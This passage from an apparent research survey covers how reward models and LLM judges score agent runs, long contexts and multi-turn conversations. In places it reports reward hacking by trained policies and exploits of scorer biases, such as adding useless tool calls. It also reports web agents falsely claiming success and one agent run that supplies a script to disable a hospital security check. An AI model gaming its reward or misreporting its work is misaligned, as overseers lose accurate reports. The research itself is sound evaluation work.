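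The choice of training pairs mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues picked the most complex tasks first, so larger training sets were less complex on average, and 40,000 pairs gave worse results than 30,000. They had earlier trained a model to grade responses one at a time, but it learned to reproduce the spread of grades in the training set and did poorly on new tasks.

The two scalar models in the table also score more than chat. InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on 2.4 million pairs that included mathematics and code, which tool calls closely resemble.

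### Labels for every step

Whether a tool call is right often depends on what came before it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five agents on 200 tasks, including web research and customer service. Experts labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as correct, wrong or neutral. A neutral step, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead, is reasonable but makes no clear progress. Every step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects that mistake.

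Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult suggestions from three language models but evidently did not just copy them, since their final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time.

In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as step scorers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of the runs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning reached 71.0% and 57.5% on the same two measures.

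These accuracies look less impressive next to a simple baseline. The paper's proportion of correct steps implies that a scorer that marked every step as correct would be right about 63% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.4%. On the BFCL tasks, where a larger share of steps is correct, the baseline would reach about 77%. The best model scored 81.8% there, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 64.9%.

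Two models' errors on one customer-service run illustrate the difficulty. A customer with a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. The agent offers a $50 travel certificate "as a Gold member" without checking the customer's status. It then looks up the account, finds that the customer has regular status, and asks for proof. The experts marked only the unverified offer as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash marked every step as correct. GPT-5.2 marked the unverified offer and three later steps as wrong, partly because it misread the agent's request for details as another promise of compensation.

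The run contained everything needed to label these steps, so the two models' errors seem to reflect limited ability. Both models also routinely write text and call tools, so the format is unlikely to have been new to them. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and models often marked them as correct. Part of the difficulty may be inherent in the task, because the value of an exploratory step sometimes becomes clear only later.

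### Verdicts on web agents

Developers often need only a verdict on the whole run. Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 runs by four web agents and compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges. In April 2025, the best judge used GPT-4o and had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it judged successful had failed. Its recall, the share of successful runs it identified, was 83.1%.

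The official checks for these tasks use fixed rules and err in the other direction. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was 55.9%. In one task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. A full-sentence answer fails because the rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

The two kinds of error distort estimates of how good an agent is, as the success rates for two agents show.

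| Agent and task set | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on WebArena | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL on WebArena | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o on VisualWebArena | 35.9% | 47.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL on VisualWebArena | 21.7% | 34.8% | 17.4% |

On WebArena, the judge and the rule-based evaluation both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by 9 points. A developer who checked the judge against the rule-based evaluation would therefore miss the error.

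Some of the judge's mistakes came from relying on the agent's own account. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success. The judge accepted both claims. Such a judge would probably also accept the travel agent's warm confirmation of an unpaid flight.

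Giving a judge more information did not always help. Lù and colleagues tested a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, with a screenshot of the final page, a text version of the page, or both. Its precision was 64.5% with the screenshot alone and 62.1% with both.

Newer judges seem to be more cautious. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges in November 2026 on 292 of these runs, of which 32% had succeeded. The LLM judges had a precision of 77% to 89%, but accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. The paper also tested Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. It had a precision of 65.3%, a recall of 88.0%, and the highest F1 score, which combines the two, at 75.0%. The GPT-4o judge had an F1 score of 75.9% in 2025. The two results aren't directly comparable because the later test used fewer task sets and shortened inputs. Still, they suggest that judges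 have gained precision mainly by rejecting more runs.

That can be a good tradeoff for a developer filtering training data, where precision matters most. But LLM judges remain poor at spotting unintended side effects, with F1 scores of 27% to 34%, compared with 84% to 90% for repetitive loops.

In 2025, the GPT-4o judge's precision ranged from 63.0% on VisualWebArena to 94.6% on a set of basic office tasks. Differences between the task sets may partly explain this range, because precision rises with an agent's success rate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends the comparison with human labels to phone agents and newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

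### Pairs of complete runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of complete runs, called Plan-RewardBench. Both runs in a pair start from the same request and the same tools. The pairs cover four kinds of situation:

- planning and carrying out a task with several constraints (484 pairs)
- recovering from tool errors or empty results (361 pairs)
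- requests for which the available tools are unnecessary or unsuitable (275 pairs)
- requests that the agent should refuse for safety reasons (51 pairs)

About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various language models. The rest contain deliberate faults. A program might swap a budget or repeat a failed call, or a language model might slightly change the agent's text in a good run but not its tool calls. These edits produce bad runs that resemble good ones in length and style.

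Language models also supplied the labels. A panel of them graded each run from 1 to 5 under written criteria. The team then paired runs with different grades and kept a pair only if a direct comparison of the two runs confirmed their order.

Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. If each person chose the first and second run equally often, these values would mean they agreed on roughly 85% and 93% of the pairs. These figures don't measure how often people agreed with the models' labels.

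Some labels are debatable. In one pair, a user asks whether a storm will affect a children's football practice, and the agent's only tools search for wallpaper. Both runs wrongly offer to check the weather with other tools. The label marks the first run as better because the second also asks whether the user has a preferred weather website, which suggests that the agent can browse the web, but a reasonable person could call the pair a tie.

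The table shows accuracy for five of the scorers. Chance is 50% throughout, because Wang and colleagues averaged each judge's results over both orders. The overall average also includes three other planning categories.

| Scorer | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusals | Unsuitable tools | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
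| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (judge) | 60.2% | 68.7% | 57.4% | 60.3% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% | 66.5% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of all the scorers, 69.96%, with the 70-billion-parameter scalar model close behind at 69.21%. A larger scalar model isn't always better, since one with 27 billion parameters averaged only 52.8%.

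On safety refusals, the six scalar models scored between 49.0% and 58.5%. With 51 pairs, random guessing would score within 14 points of 50% about 95% of the time, so none of the six was clearly better than guessing. GPT-5 was clearly better, at 84.8%, but other judges scored as low as 40.7%, so general language models are not necessarily good at this task.

Scorers with an accuracy below 70% can still be useful. Wang and colleagues generated four runs for each task in a newer version of BFCL and used different scorers to pick one. The first run succeeded on 48.7% of the tasks. The runs picked by Qwen-Plus succeeded on 55.1% and those picked by the Skywork scalar model on 52.1%, while perfect picks would have succeeded on 61.5%.

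### Long runs

Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, most steeply for LLM judges, and several scorers did worse than chance at that length. The longest single run has 29,622 tokens, so lengths above 32,000 must combine both runs of a pair, which a judge reads together. A scalar model reads one run at a time, which may explain why its accuracy fell less steeply. Probably few pairs are this long, because the average run has between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens, depending on the category.

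The pattern differs when length is measured in turns. The judges' accuracy was 60.2% for runs of up to five turns, 71.8% for 16 to 20 turns, and 65.8% beyond 30. Scalar models scored 56.8%, 64.8% and 52.0% on the same ranges. However, the kind of task also changes with the number of turns. Runs with unsuitable tools average 2.2 turns, while error-recovery runs average 15.4. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. Studies that artificially lengthen inputs, such as LongRM, address that effect more directly.

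### Four patterns in the errors

Wang and colleagues also read the scorers' mistakes and describe several recurring patterns, without measuring how common each one is.

Scorers tended to prefer runs that called tools first, even when the agent could answer the question directly. An agent could exploit this by adding useless calls. Training a scorer on tool data does not necessarily fix this. When the largest scorer trained by Agarwal and colleagues chose among a small agent's outputs, the agent's total errors fell from 742 to 573, but errors on requests that no tool could satisfy rose from 185 to 210. Only 10,000 of the scorer's 180,000 training pairs covered requests that lacked the necessary information. In nearly all the others, the better response was presumably a call, so the scorer could have learned to favour calls whether or not they were needed.

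Scorers also gave too little weight to changes in the user's instructions. For example, if the user moves a flight from 14 May to 15 May halfway through, a scorer may still give a higher score to the run that successfully books 14 May.

Scorers had similar trouble with blind retries, tending to reward the attempt to recover even when repeating the call could not help. In one of the paper's examples, a drawing tool rejects a colour because a fourth value is missing, and the agent adds the value and tries again. In the paired run, the same tool returns an image without its data, and the agent requests the image again without changing anything.

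Finally, judges often failed to penalise a violation that followed many good turns, even though the worst episode determines the grade under the benchmark's criteria. In one long run, an agent helps a hospital employee with a series of technical problems. The employee then asks for a script to switch off a security check on the hospital's tablets. The agent refuses in one version of the run and provides the script in the other.

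This mistake must come from how the scorer judges the last turn after reading the others. The two versions share all their earlier turns, so the credit for those turns is the same for both and cancels. Adding up credit over the turns therefore would not explain the mistake, and neither a prompt-level offset nor potential shaping could cause it.

### Shift or difficulty

The benchmarks don't show whether distribution shift explains these errors, because they don't compare agent runs with equally difficult material that resembles the reward models' training data. If a reward model scores 90% on a chat benchmark and 65% on agent runs, the gap may arise because the runs are unfamiliar or because the chat pairs are easier.

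The experimenters also did not control the training data, because most of the reward models came from other groups, who trained them on different mixtures of chat, code and mathematics. The general judges were almost certainly trained on tool calls, since their developers sell them as agents. But they did little better than the scalar models on Plan-RewardBench, where the best of each kind scored less than a point apart. This suggests that much of the difficulty would remain even for a scorer well trained on the tool-call format.

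The results by category also don't simply get worse as the data looks less like chat. Error-recovery runs, with their logs and failed calls, look least like chat, yet the Skywork scalar model had its best result on them and outperformed every other scorer there. Scalar models did worst on refusals, which are common in chat data. Wang and colleagues suggest that an error message is an explicit signal that a scalar model can use, while a flaw in a plan is often implicit.

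But limited ability does not explain everything. On hard multi-turn planning, GPT-5 scored 45.8%, while a judge with only 4 billion parameters scored 60.2%. The category has 73 pairs, so chance may explain some of the gap, but GPT-5 also trailed by 11.6 points on 158 hard single-turn pairs. GPT-5 may also judge which run is better by a different standard from the one used for the labels. In one planning pair, both runs reach the right answer, and one loses because it repeats an addition whose result it already had. A capable judge might reasonably give this repetition less weight than it has in the labels.

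The gains from training on tool data are the best evidence for shift, but they are only half of the necessary comparison. Suppose a chat-trained scorer gets 80% of chat pairs and 65% of tool pairs right. If a tool-trained scorer built on the same base model gets 75% on chat and 60% on tools, the tool pairs are harder for both. If the tool-trained scorer instead gets 65% on chat and 80% on tools, each scorer does better on the kind of data it was trained on, and shift is the likelier explanation. Razin and colleagues found this second pattern with reward models trained on either chat or mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their tool-trained scorers on tool use, but the comparison also needs those scorers' results on chat.

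These benchmarks provide even less evidence about the formal ambiguities. Like the experiments on edited answers, the paired tests cannot detect prompt-level offsets. The error-recovery pairs come closest to testing for absorbed dynamics, because some of their calls return errors or nothing. But the runs are recordings, so the tools' behavior never changes.

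## Tests with long contexts and many turns

A long conversation gives the scorer more text to read than a short one and contains more decisions, each of which can affect what happens later. Many tests change both at once. On Plan-RewardBench, accuracy fell sharply on the longest inputs but showed no steady decline with the number of turns. The distinction matters in practice because improving a scorer's ability to read long text doesn't help if it is judging the wrong thing.

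### Finding the evidence in a long text

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models judge answers that depend on a long text. It has 1,900 items, most of them between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens long. The model chooses between two answers in 1,000 items and ranks two, three or four answers in the other 900. The tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising, citing sources and debugging code.

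The two answers come from different models in half of the pairs and from the same model in the rest. To get a worse answer from the same model, the team removed relevant documents from its input, cut off part of the text or added thousands of tokens of distracting text. The team used automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, to decide which answer was better. An answer written without the key document can read as well as one written with it, so a judge often has to find the relevant passage to tell them apart.

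Tang and colleagues first tested four LLM judges on two kinds of task, with 150 pairs at each of seven lengths. The best judge was almost always right on questions about a document of under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. On a reasoning task with 128,000 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter judge scored 0%.

A judge that guessed would be right half the time, so a score of 0% must have another cause. Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to follow the required output format when the input was long. A judge that returned a usable verdict on 20% of the pairs, and guessed on those, would score 10%. Other judges returned verdicts that were not based on the text, or wrote an explanation that favoured one answer and then chose the other. Two judges scored exactly 0% at every length from 16,000 tokens up because the models they were built on can process only about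 8,000.

The team needed reliable labels to train better judges on texts that even strong models misjudge. They showed a strong model only the passages that mattered and recorded its verdict. They then padded the text back to full length with irrelevant passages and kept the verdict as the label. A second stage of training favoured outputs whose explanation agreed with the verdict. The table shows accuracy on pairs, where chance is 50%.

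| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, before | 65.4% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after | 65.4% | 55.4% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.9% | 48.2% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 60.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Training raised Con-J's average score across the six lengths from 30.7% to 58.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 38.4% to 62.1%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.1%. Much of the gain probably came from the judges returning usable verdicts again, since both stayed within 6 points of chance between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The mix of tasks changes with length (the safety questions, for instance, stop at 16,000 tokens), so the tests at different lengths aren't equally difficult, and the high scores at 128,000 tokens don't show that longer texts are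 easier to judge.

Two scalar reward models gained only about 2 points from similar training. Tang and colleagues suggest that these models were already accurate and that there was too little long-context data. A scalar model also can't return an unusable verdict, so training had no such errors to correct.

Newer judges handle long contexts much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* repeated the test in November 2026 on 243 pairs of up to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right on 81.3% of them without written reasoning and 82.7% with it, and its accuracy did not decline steadily with length. The small model Kev-4B fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to 59.3% at 8,000 and about 56% at 16,000 and 32,000. Two other models scored about 46% overall, mainly because they accept at most 32,000 tokens and returned no verdict on most of the longest pairs. On the pairs they answered, they scored 74% and 70%.

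A small context window can also distort best-of-n selection. Shum and colleagues point out that a software run too long for the window gets no valid score, so selection drops it even if its solution is correct. Selection therefore favours shorter runs, whether or not they are better.

### Scoring a reply or a conversation

The next problem would remain even if a reward model read its input perfectly. Suppose a user asks how long a football match lasts, and that of every 100 people who ask this, 60 mean soccer and 40 mean American football. The assistant can answer "Ninety minutes" or ask which sport the user means.

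Labellers who see only this first reply will probably judge it by what they would have meant. The 60 soccer fans choose the direct answer, which is right for them, and the other 40 choose the question, because the direct answer is wrong for them. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these labels perfectly scores the direct answer about 0.41 higher than the question, since ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

If the conversation continues, everyone who is asked which sport they mean names one and gets the right answer. Asking therefore helps all 100 people, while answering directly helps 60. Even if the extra turn reduces the value of a right answer by a tenth, asking is worth 0.9 on average and guessing 0.6. (If 95 of the 100 meant soccer, guessing would be better.) More labels on first replies would only confirm the 60 to 40 result, because those labels measure how good the reply looks by itself rather than how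 the conversation turns out.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue against labelling each turn separately, using the clarifying question as an example. A labeller can hardly tell whether asking a clarifying question is the better choice without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next. They propose comparing two complete conversations that begin from the same prompt.

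One experiment used lessons in which a teacher model instructs a student model, with Gemini judging which of two lessons was better. The baseline teacher was trained on Gemini's comparisons of two replies to the same history, based on their likely effect on the whole conversation. A teacher trained on comparisons of whole conversations beat the baseline in 82% of comparisons with 3 billion parameters, but in only 54.8% with 770 million. A method that learns preferences between conversations directly, without first turning them into scores, beat the baseline in 95.1% of comparisons at the larger size and 72.3% at the smaller. Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so the experiment measures how well each method satisfied Gemini, not how people would choose.

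A second baseline removed the need to predict by continuing the conversation after each of the two replies and labelling the replies by which ending was better. In a comparison with a smaller judge, it won only 48.5% of the time against the first baseline. Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons why even these labels fall short. The labels depend on the policy that continued the conversation, so they go out of date as the policy trains. They also compare only replies to the same history, so they contain no evidence about whether that history was worth reaching, which leaves each context with its own free offset.

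In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated users who meant different things by the same question. They ranked clarifying questions by how often the final answer matched what each user wanted. This gave better results than ranking the same questions with a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table shows the F1 scores of the final answers.

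| Base model | Ranked by the reward model | Ranked by the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The outcome labels also had the advantage of using the known correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so part of the gain may come from better information instead of from looking a turn ahead. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary labelling favours a direct answer over a question, but the comparison doesn't test that because it ranks questions only against other questions.

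### Histories that another model wrote

Developers often turn a recorded dialogue into a single-turn task by treating everything before the last reply as the prompt. Gao, Zhan and colleagues point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) that this trains a policy to continue conversations that another model began. In use, the policy has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes and misunderstandings in them.

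One method has the policy hold a conversation with a simulated user, then return to a random turn and continue from there a second time. The reward model scores both complete conversations. The difference between the scores estimates how much better one reply was than the other at the turn where the conversations split, and the policy trains on that difference.

Three of the baselines use the same training loss, so the effect of who wrote the earlier turns can be separated from the effect of training on all turns instead of only the last. GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained model's on 500 dialogues.

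| Earlier turns | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% |
| Recorded | All | 58.3% | 54.6% |
| Policy's own | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Policy's own | All | 55.2% | 58.6% |

The usual approach, in the first row, gave the best replies at turn 1 and the worst at turn 5. With 500 dialogues, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. It is therefore fairly clear that the policy's own histories did better than the usual approach at turn 5, but the gap between the last two rows could easily be chance.

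A second experiment used questions from existing dialogues, which stayed the same whatever the policy replied. On one dataset, training on all turns with recorded histories gave a win rate of 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training on only the last turn. When the histories contained the policy's own replies, training on all turns gave 79.6% and training on only the last turn gave 73.4%. Training on more turns therefore helped only when the policy had written the earlier replies.

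The reward model stayed fixed in all these experiments, so they measure a mismatch in the policy's training. A reward model can have the same problem if its preference pairs come from recorded conversations, because it will have to score replies to histories unlike any it was trained on.

### Multi-turn training since 2025

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model becomes harder to exploit when the policy has to continue its own conversations. They trained a mental-health counselling model with a Bradley-Terry scorer based on psychologists' judgments. The scorer ranked 78.5% of its test pairs correctly.

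The policy was first trained on single replies to recorded conversations. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate test of multi-turn counselling, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay". If the policy had written several replies in the same conversation, the reward model's input would have included the repeated openings, and it might have penalised them.

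In the multi-turn version, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in its context, and the average of these scores was the reward for the conversation. The MindEval score again rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The policy picked up some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice between set options.

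These habits complicate the argument about clarifying questions. Judging a reply by itself leads to too few questions in the football example, but scoring single replies encouraged formulaic questions in the counselling experiment, so the error can go in either direction.

Other recent papers mostly offer tests rather than explanations. *InterMT* (2025) has judges compare single turns and entire conversations in dialogues that mix text and images, with human labels for both. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations about documents and inserts known types of error. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single prompt. It tests policies, but the design would also suit reward models. A reward model could score the same two answers to the same request twice, once with the request presented as a conversation and once as a single prompt.

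### Reading, unit or offset

The failures on Long-RewardBench occur mostly because the scorer has trouble reading the text or keeping track of the instructions. The scorer compares answers to one question, so later turns and offsets don't contribute to these failures. GPT-5.6's results suggest that stronger models can overcome many of them.

The preference for "Ninety minutes" comes from scoring the reply without the turns that follow it. The whole exchange fits in a few lines, so a larger context window wouldn't change the result, and both replies answer the same prompt, so no offset is needed. Labels that take later turns into account correct the preference, but a developer who adds them up counts the same outcome more than once. If the question gets 0.9 for where it leads and the answer that follows gets 1, the total is 1.9 for a conversation worth 0.9. Each additional question would raise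 the total further.

Offsets may have contributed to the rising score in the multi-turn version of the counselling experiment, because Baldo and colleagues averaged scores over several replies, and each reply changes the context in which the reward model scores the next. However, they didn't measure the offsets. Offsets can't explain the habits that also appeared in single-reply training, where all the competing replies shared a context.

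Scoring the complete conversation once doesn't necessarily remove the offset either. If a reward model learned only from comparisons of alternative last replies to the same history, its scores for two conversations that diverged earlier can still be offset by different constants. To remove the offset, the training data have to compare whole conversations, as the data of Shani and colleagues did.

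None of the studies cited here separates the three causes. Gao and colleagues come closest, since they varied the histories and which turns were trained, but they kept the reward model fixed. An experiment on all three causes could begin with short dialogues like the one about football. Adding irrelevant text that leaves the right verdict unchanged would test how well the reward model reads longer contexts. Collecting labels on the same first replies, both alone and with the rest of the conversation, would measure the effect of the unit being judged. To look for offsets, experimenters could ask people to compare complete conversations that split at the first turn, then check whether the summed turn scores predict people's choices. Offsets are the likely cause if the sums predict those choices poorly, the reward model still ranks replies within each context correctly, and one constant per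 context corrects the sums on new conversations.

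## Step scores under a new policy or environment

Some steps, such as a clarifying question or a fare search, are valuable only for what they lead to, so a good step score has to take later events into account. Those events depend on the policy that continues from the step and on the tools it calls. If either changes, an accurate score can become wrong even though the step is the same.

### Value and advantage

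The optimal value of a state, V\*(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state if it makes the best choices from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and makes the best choices afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one.

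Suppose the travel agent has found a suitable fare and receives a reward of 1 if it makes a valid booking. If it places a hold before paying, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it goes straight to the payment page, it succeeds 70% of the time, because the price sometimes rises before it can pay. The state has a value of 0.9, so placing the hold has an advantage of 0 and going straight to the payment page has an advantage of −0.2. The reward for either step is 0, because neither completes the booking.

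Advantages matter here because people may judge steps by them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, write the probability that people prefer one stretch of behaviour to another in a general form:

P(people prefer run 1) = σ(sum of g over run 1 − sum of g over run 2)

In the usual preference model, g is the reward for each step. In the alternative regret model, g is the optimal advantage, A\*. Regret is the negative of the total advantage. Training finds the g that best fits people's choices, but the formula doesn't show whether that g is a reward or an advantage. If people judge how good the decisions were, developers who think they are learning a reward are learning an approximation of A\*.

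Total reward and regret can differ even in a simple maze where every step earns −1. Two steps have a total reward of −2 whether they lead towards the exit or away from it. But the steps towards the exit have a regret of 0, and the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

### Harmless until the dynamics change

Using the exact advantage as a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. No action has a reward above 0, and every state has an action with a reward of 0, so the best possible total from any state is 0. Since this total is the same whichever state the agent reaches next, the best action is the one with the highest immediate score. This holds for any discount rate used in training, which removes an ambiguity that single-step preferences otherwise leave.

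A learned approximation is less safe. Its highest score in some state might be 0.05 instead of 0, and an agent that can return to that state could collect the 0.05 repeatedly. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids, comparing policies that maximise the total score with policies that take the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which would do better, based on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop and whether it ought to finish the task.

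Even the exact advantage can mislead if the environment changes. Suppose the airline shortens its holds, and they now often expire during payment. Placing a hold then leads to a valid booking only 40% of the time, while the payment page still succeeds 70% of the time.

| Action | Old success rate | Old advantage | New success rate | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a hold | 90% | 0 | 40% | −0.3 |
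| Go to the payment page | 70% | −0.2 | 70% | 0 |

An agent trained on the old advantages would keep placing holds, while one trained on the actual reward, which is 1 for a valid booking, would learn to stop. As in the broken-search example, the score still reflects the old environment's dynamics.

Knox and colleagues mention changing dynamics in one sentence, as a reason someone might prefer to learn a reward, but they don't test this. Their method for learning a reward from regret-based preferences has to approximate the optimal advantage again each time training changes the reward, which is hard to do for a language model.

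### Conversations with several turns

The same work applies this argument to chat models. Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues trained policies to maximise the score of each reply separately, as if the conversation ended there. The algorithm is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. If it is a reward, the algorithm ignores everything the reply leads to, a choice Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If it is an advantage, it already includes the later turns, so picking the highest-scoring reply each time is correct.

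Whether the second interpretation is right depends on the labels. In the earlier example of a flight to London, asking which airport the user wants had an immediate reward of 0.2 and a total reward over the conversation of 1.1, while booking at once had 0.5 and 0.8. If labellers judge the immediate reward, about 57% will prefer booking. If they judge the total, about 57% will prefer asking. A reward model can fit either set of labels perfectly, but the agent will learn to ask only if the labels reflect the total.

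Even if people judge decisions, offsets still make it unsafe to add scores over turns, because a score can rank replies exactly as the advantage does without giving the best reply a zero. One remedy is to subtract the highest score available in each state. In 90 small grids, this removed the difference between maximising the total and choosing the best immediate score. Knox and colleagues advise against it in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had in fact judged by reward. The subtraction would also be hard to apply to a chat model, which can give an enormous number of replies.

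### Do people judge decisions?

The evidence that people judge this way comes mainly from the 2022 experiments by Knox and colleagues, in which the regret model fitted human choices better and needed fewer labels to learn from. The 2023 experiments used artificial preferences generated by the regret model, so they show what would follow if people judged decisions but add no evidence that people do.

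Comparisons of complete runs often can't show whether labellers judge results or decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that models based on these two kinds of judgement predict the same preferences when both runs start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The models differ when they compare single steps or unfinished runs, or when chance affects the result. For example, one travel agent might book a connection that works 95% of the time, but the traveller misses it, while another books one that works 30% of the time, and the traveller makes it. A labeller who judges results would prefer the second agent, and one who judges decisions would prefer the first.

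Judging decisions is also hard. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know the advantage or can estimate it, and proposes a model between the two. The objection is strong for agents because a person comparing two tool calls has to guess what each tool will return. Someone who believes holds are reliable will prefer the hold even if the airline has already shortened it. The labels then contain the labeller's beliefs about the dynamics, and the score can be out of date before deployment.

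Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model doesn't describe all human preferences. It seems reasonable to treat learned step scores as a mixture whose proportions depend on what labellers see and know.

### Scores learned from completions

Many process reward models use rollouts, which are completions of a partly finished solution, instead of human judgment. If a language model completes the solution 16 times and 11 of the completions reach the right answer, the label is 11/16, or about 0.69. The resulting score estimates the partial solution's value under the policy that generated the completions, meaning that policy's chance of success from that point, rather than its value under the best possible choices.

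*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared step scores with the success rates of six language models. Each model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, then completed every partial solution eight more times to measure its success rate. The main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The problems came from MATH500, a set of competition problems similar to the scorer's training data, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder competition. Calibration error here is the gap between the scores and the measured success rates.

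| Policy | MATH500: solved | MATH500: calibration error | AIME: solved | AIME: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

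Overestimation accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues conclude that the scorer overestimates especially for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH500 results fit this fairly well, but on AIME the pattern across models is nearly the reverse. R1-Qwen-7B solved the most problems and had the largest error, while Llama-3.2-1B solved almost none and had the smallest.

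A possible explanation is that the scorer correctly rates many of the small model's steps as bad. The two R1 models, which learned from a larger reasoning model, may write failed solutions that look more convincing or differ more from the scorer's training data. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because each policy wrote its own partial solutions, so both the text and the policy's ability to finish it changed.

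Part of the gap may also come from a difference in what the numbers measure. The labels for the Qwen scorer combined human and automated judgments of the steps. A correct first step should get a high correctness score even if a small model has almost no chance of finishing the problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Math-Shepherd, a scorer trained on automatic rollout labels, also gave scores that were too high.

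Best-of-n selection depends only on how the scorer ranks the attempts, so overestimating success does not necessarily harm it. The Qwen scorer's calibration error on MATH500 was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, but using the scorer to choose among 64 attempts still raised that model's accuracy from 22.6% to 47.6%.

### Learning error and policy mismatch

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a step score into two parts. Let r be the score, q1 the chance that the policy that produced the training labels would succeed from this point, and q2 the chance that the policy now in use will succeed. Then

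r − q2 = (r − q1) + (q1 − q2)

The total error, r − q2, has two parts. The first, r − q1, is learning error, since r was supposed to match q1. The second, q1 − q2, is the mismatch between the two policies. If r = 0.8, q1 = 0.7 and q2 = 0.4, the total error is 0.4, of which 0.1 is learning error and 0.3 is mismatch.

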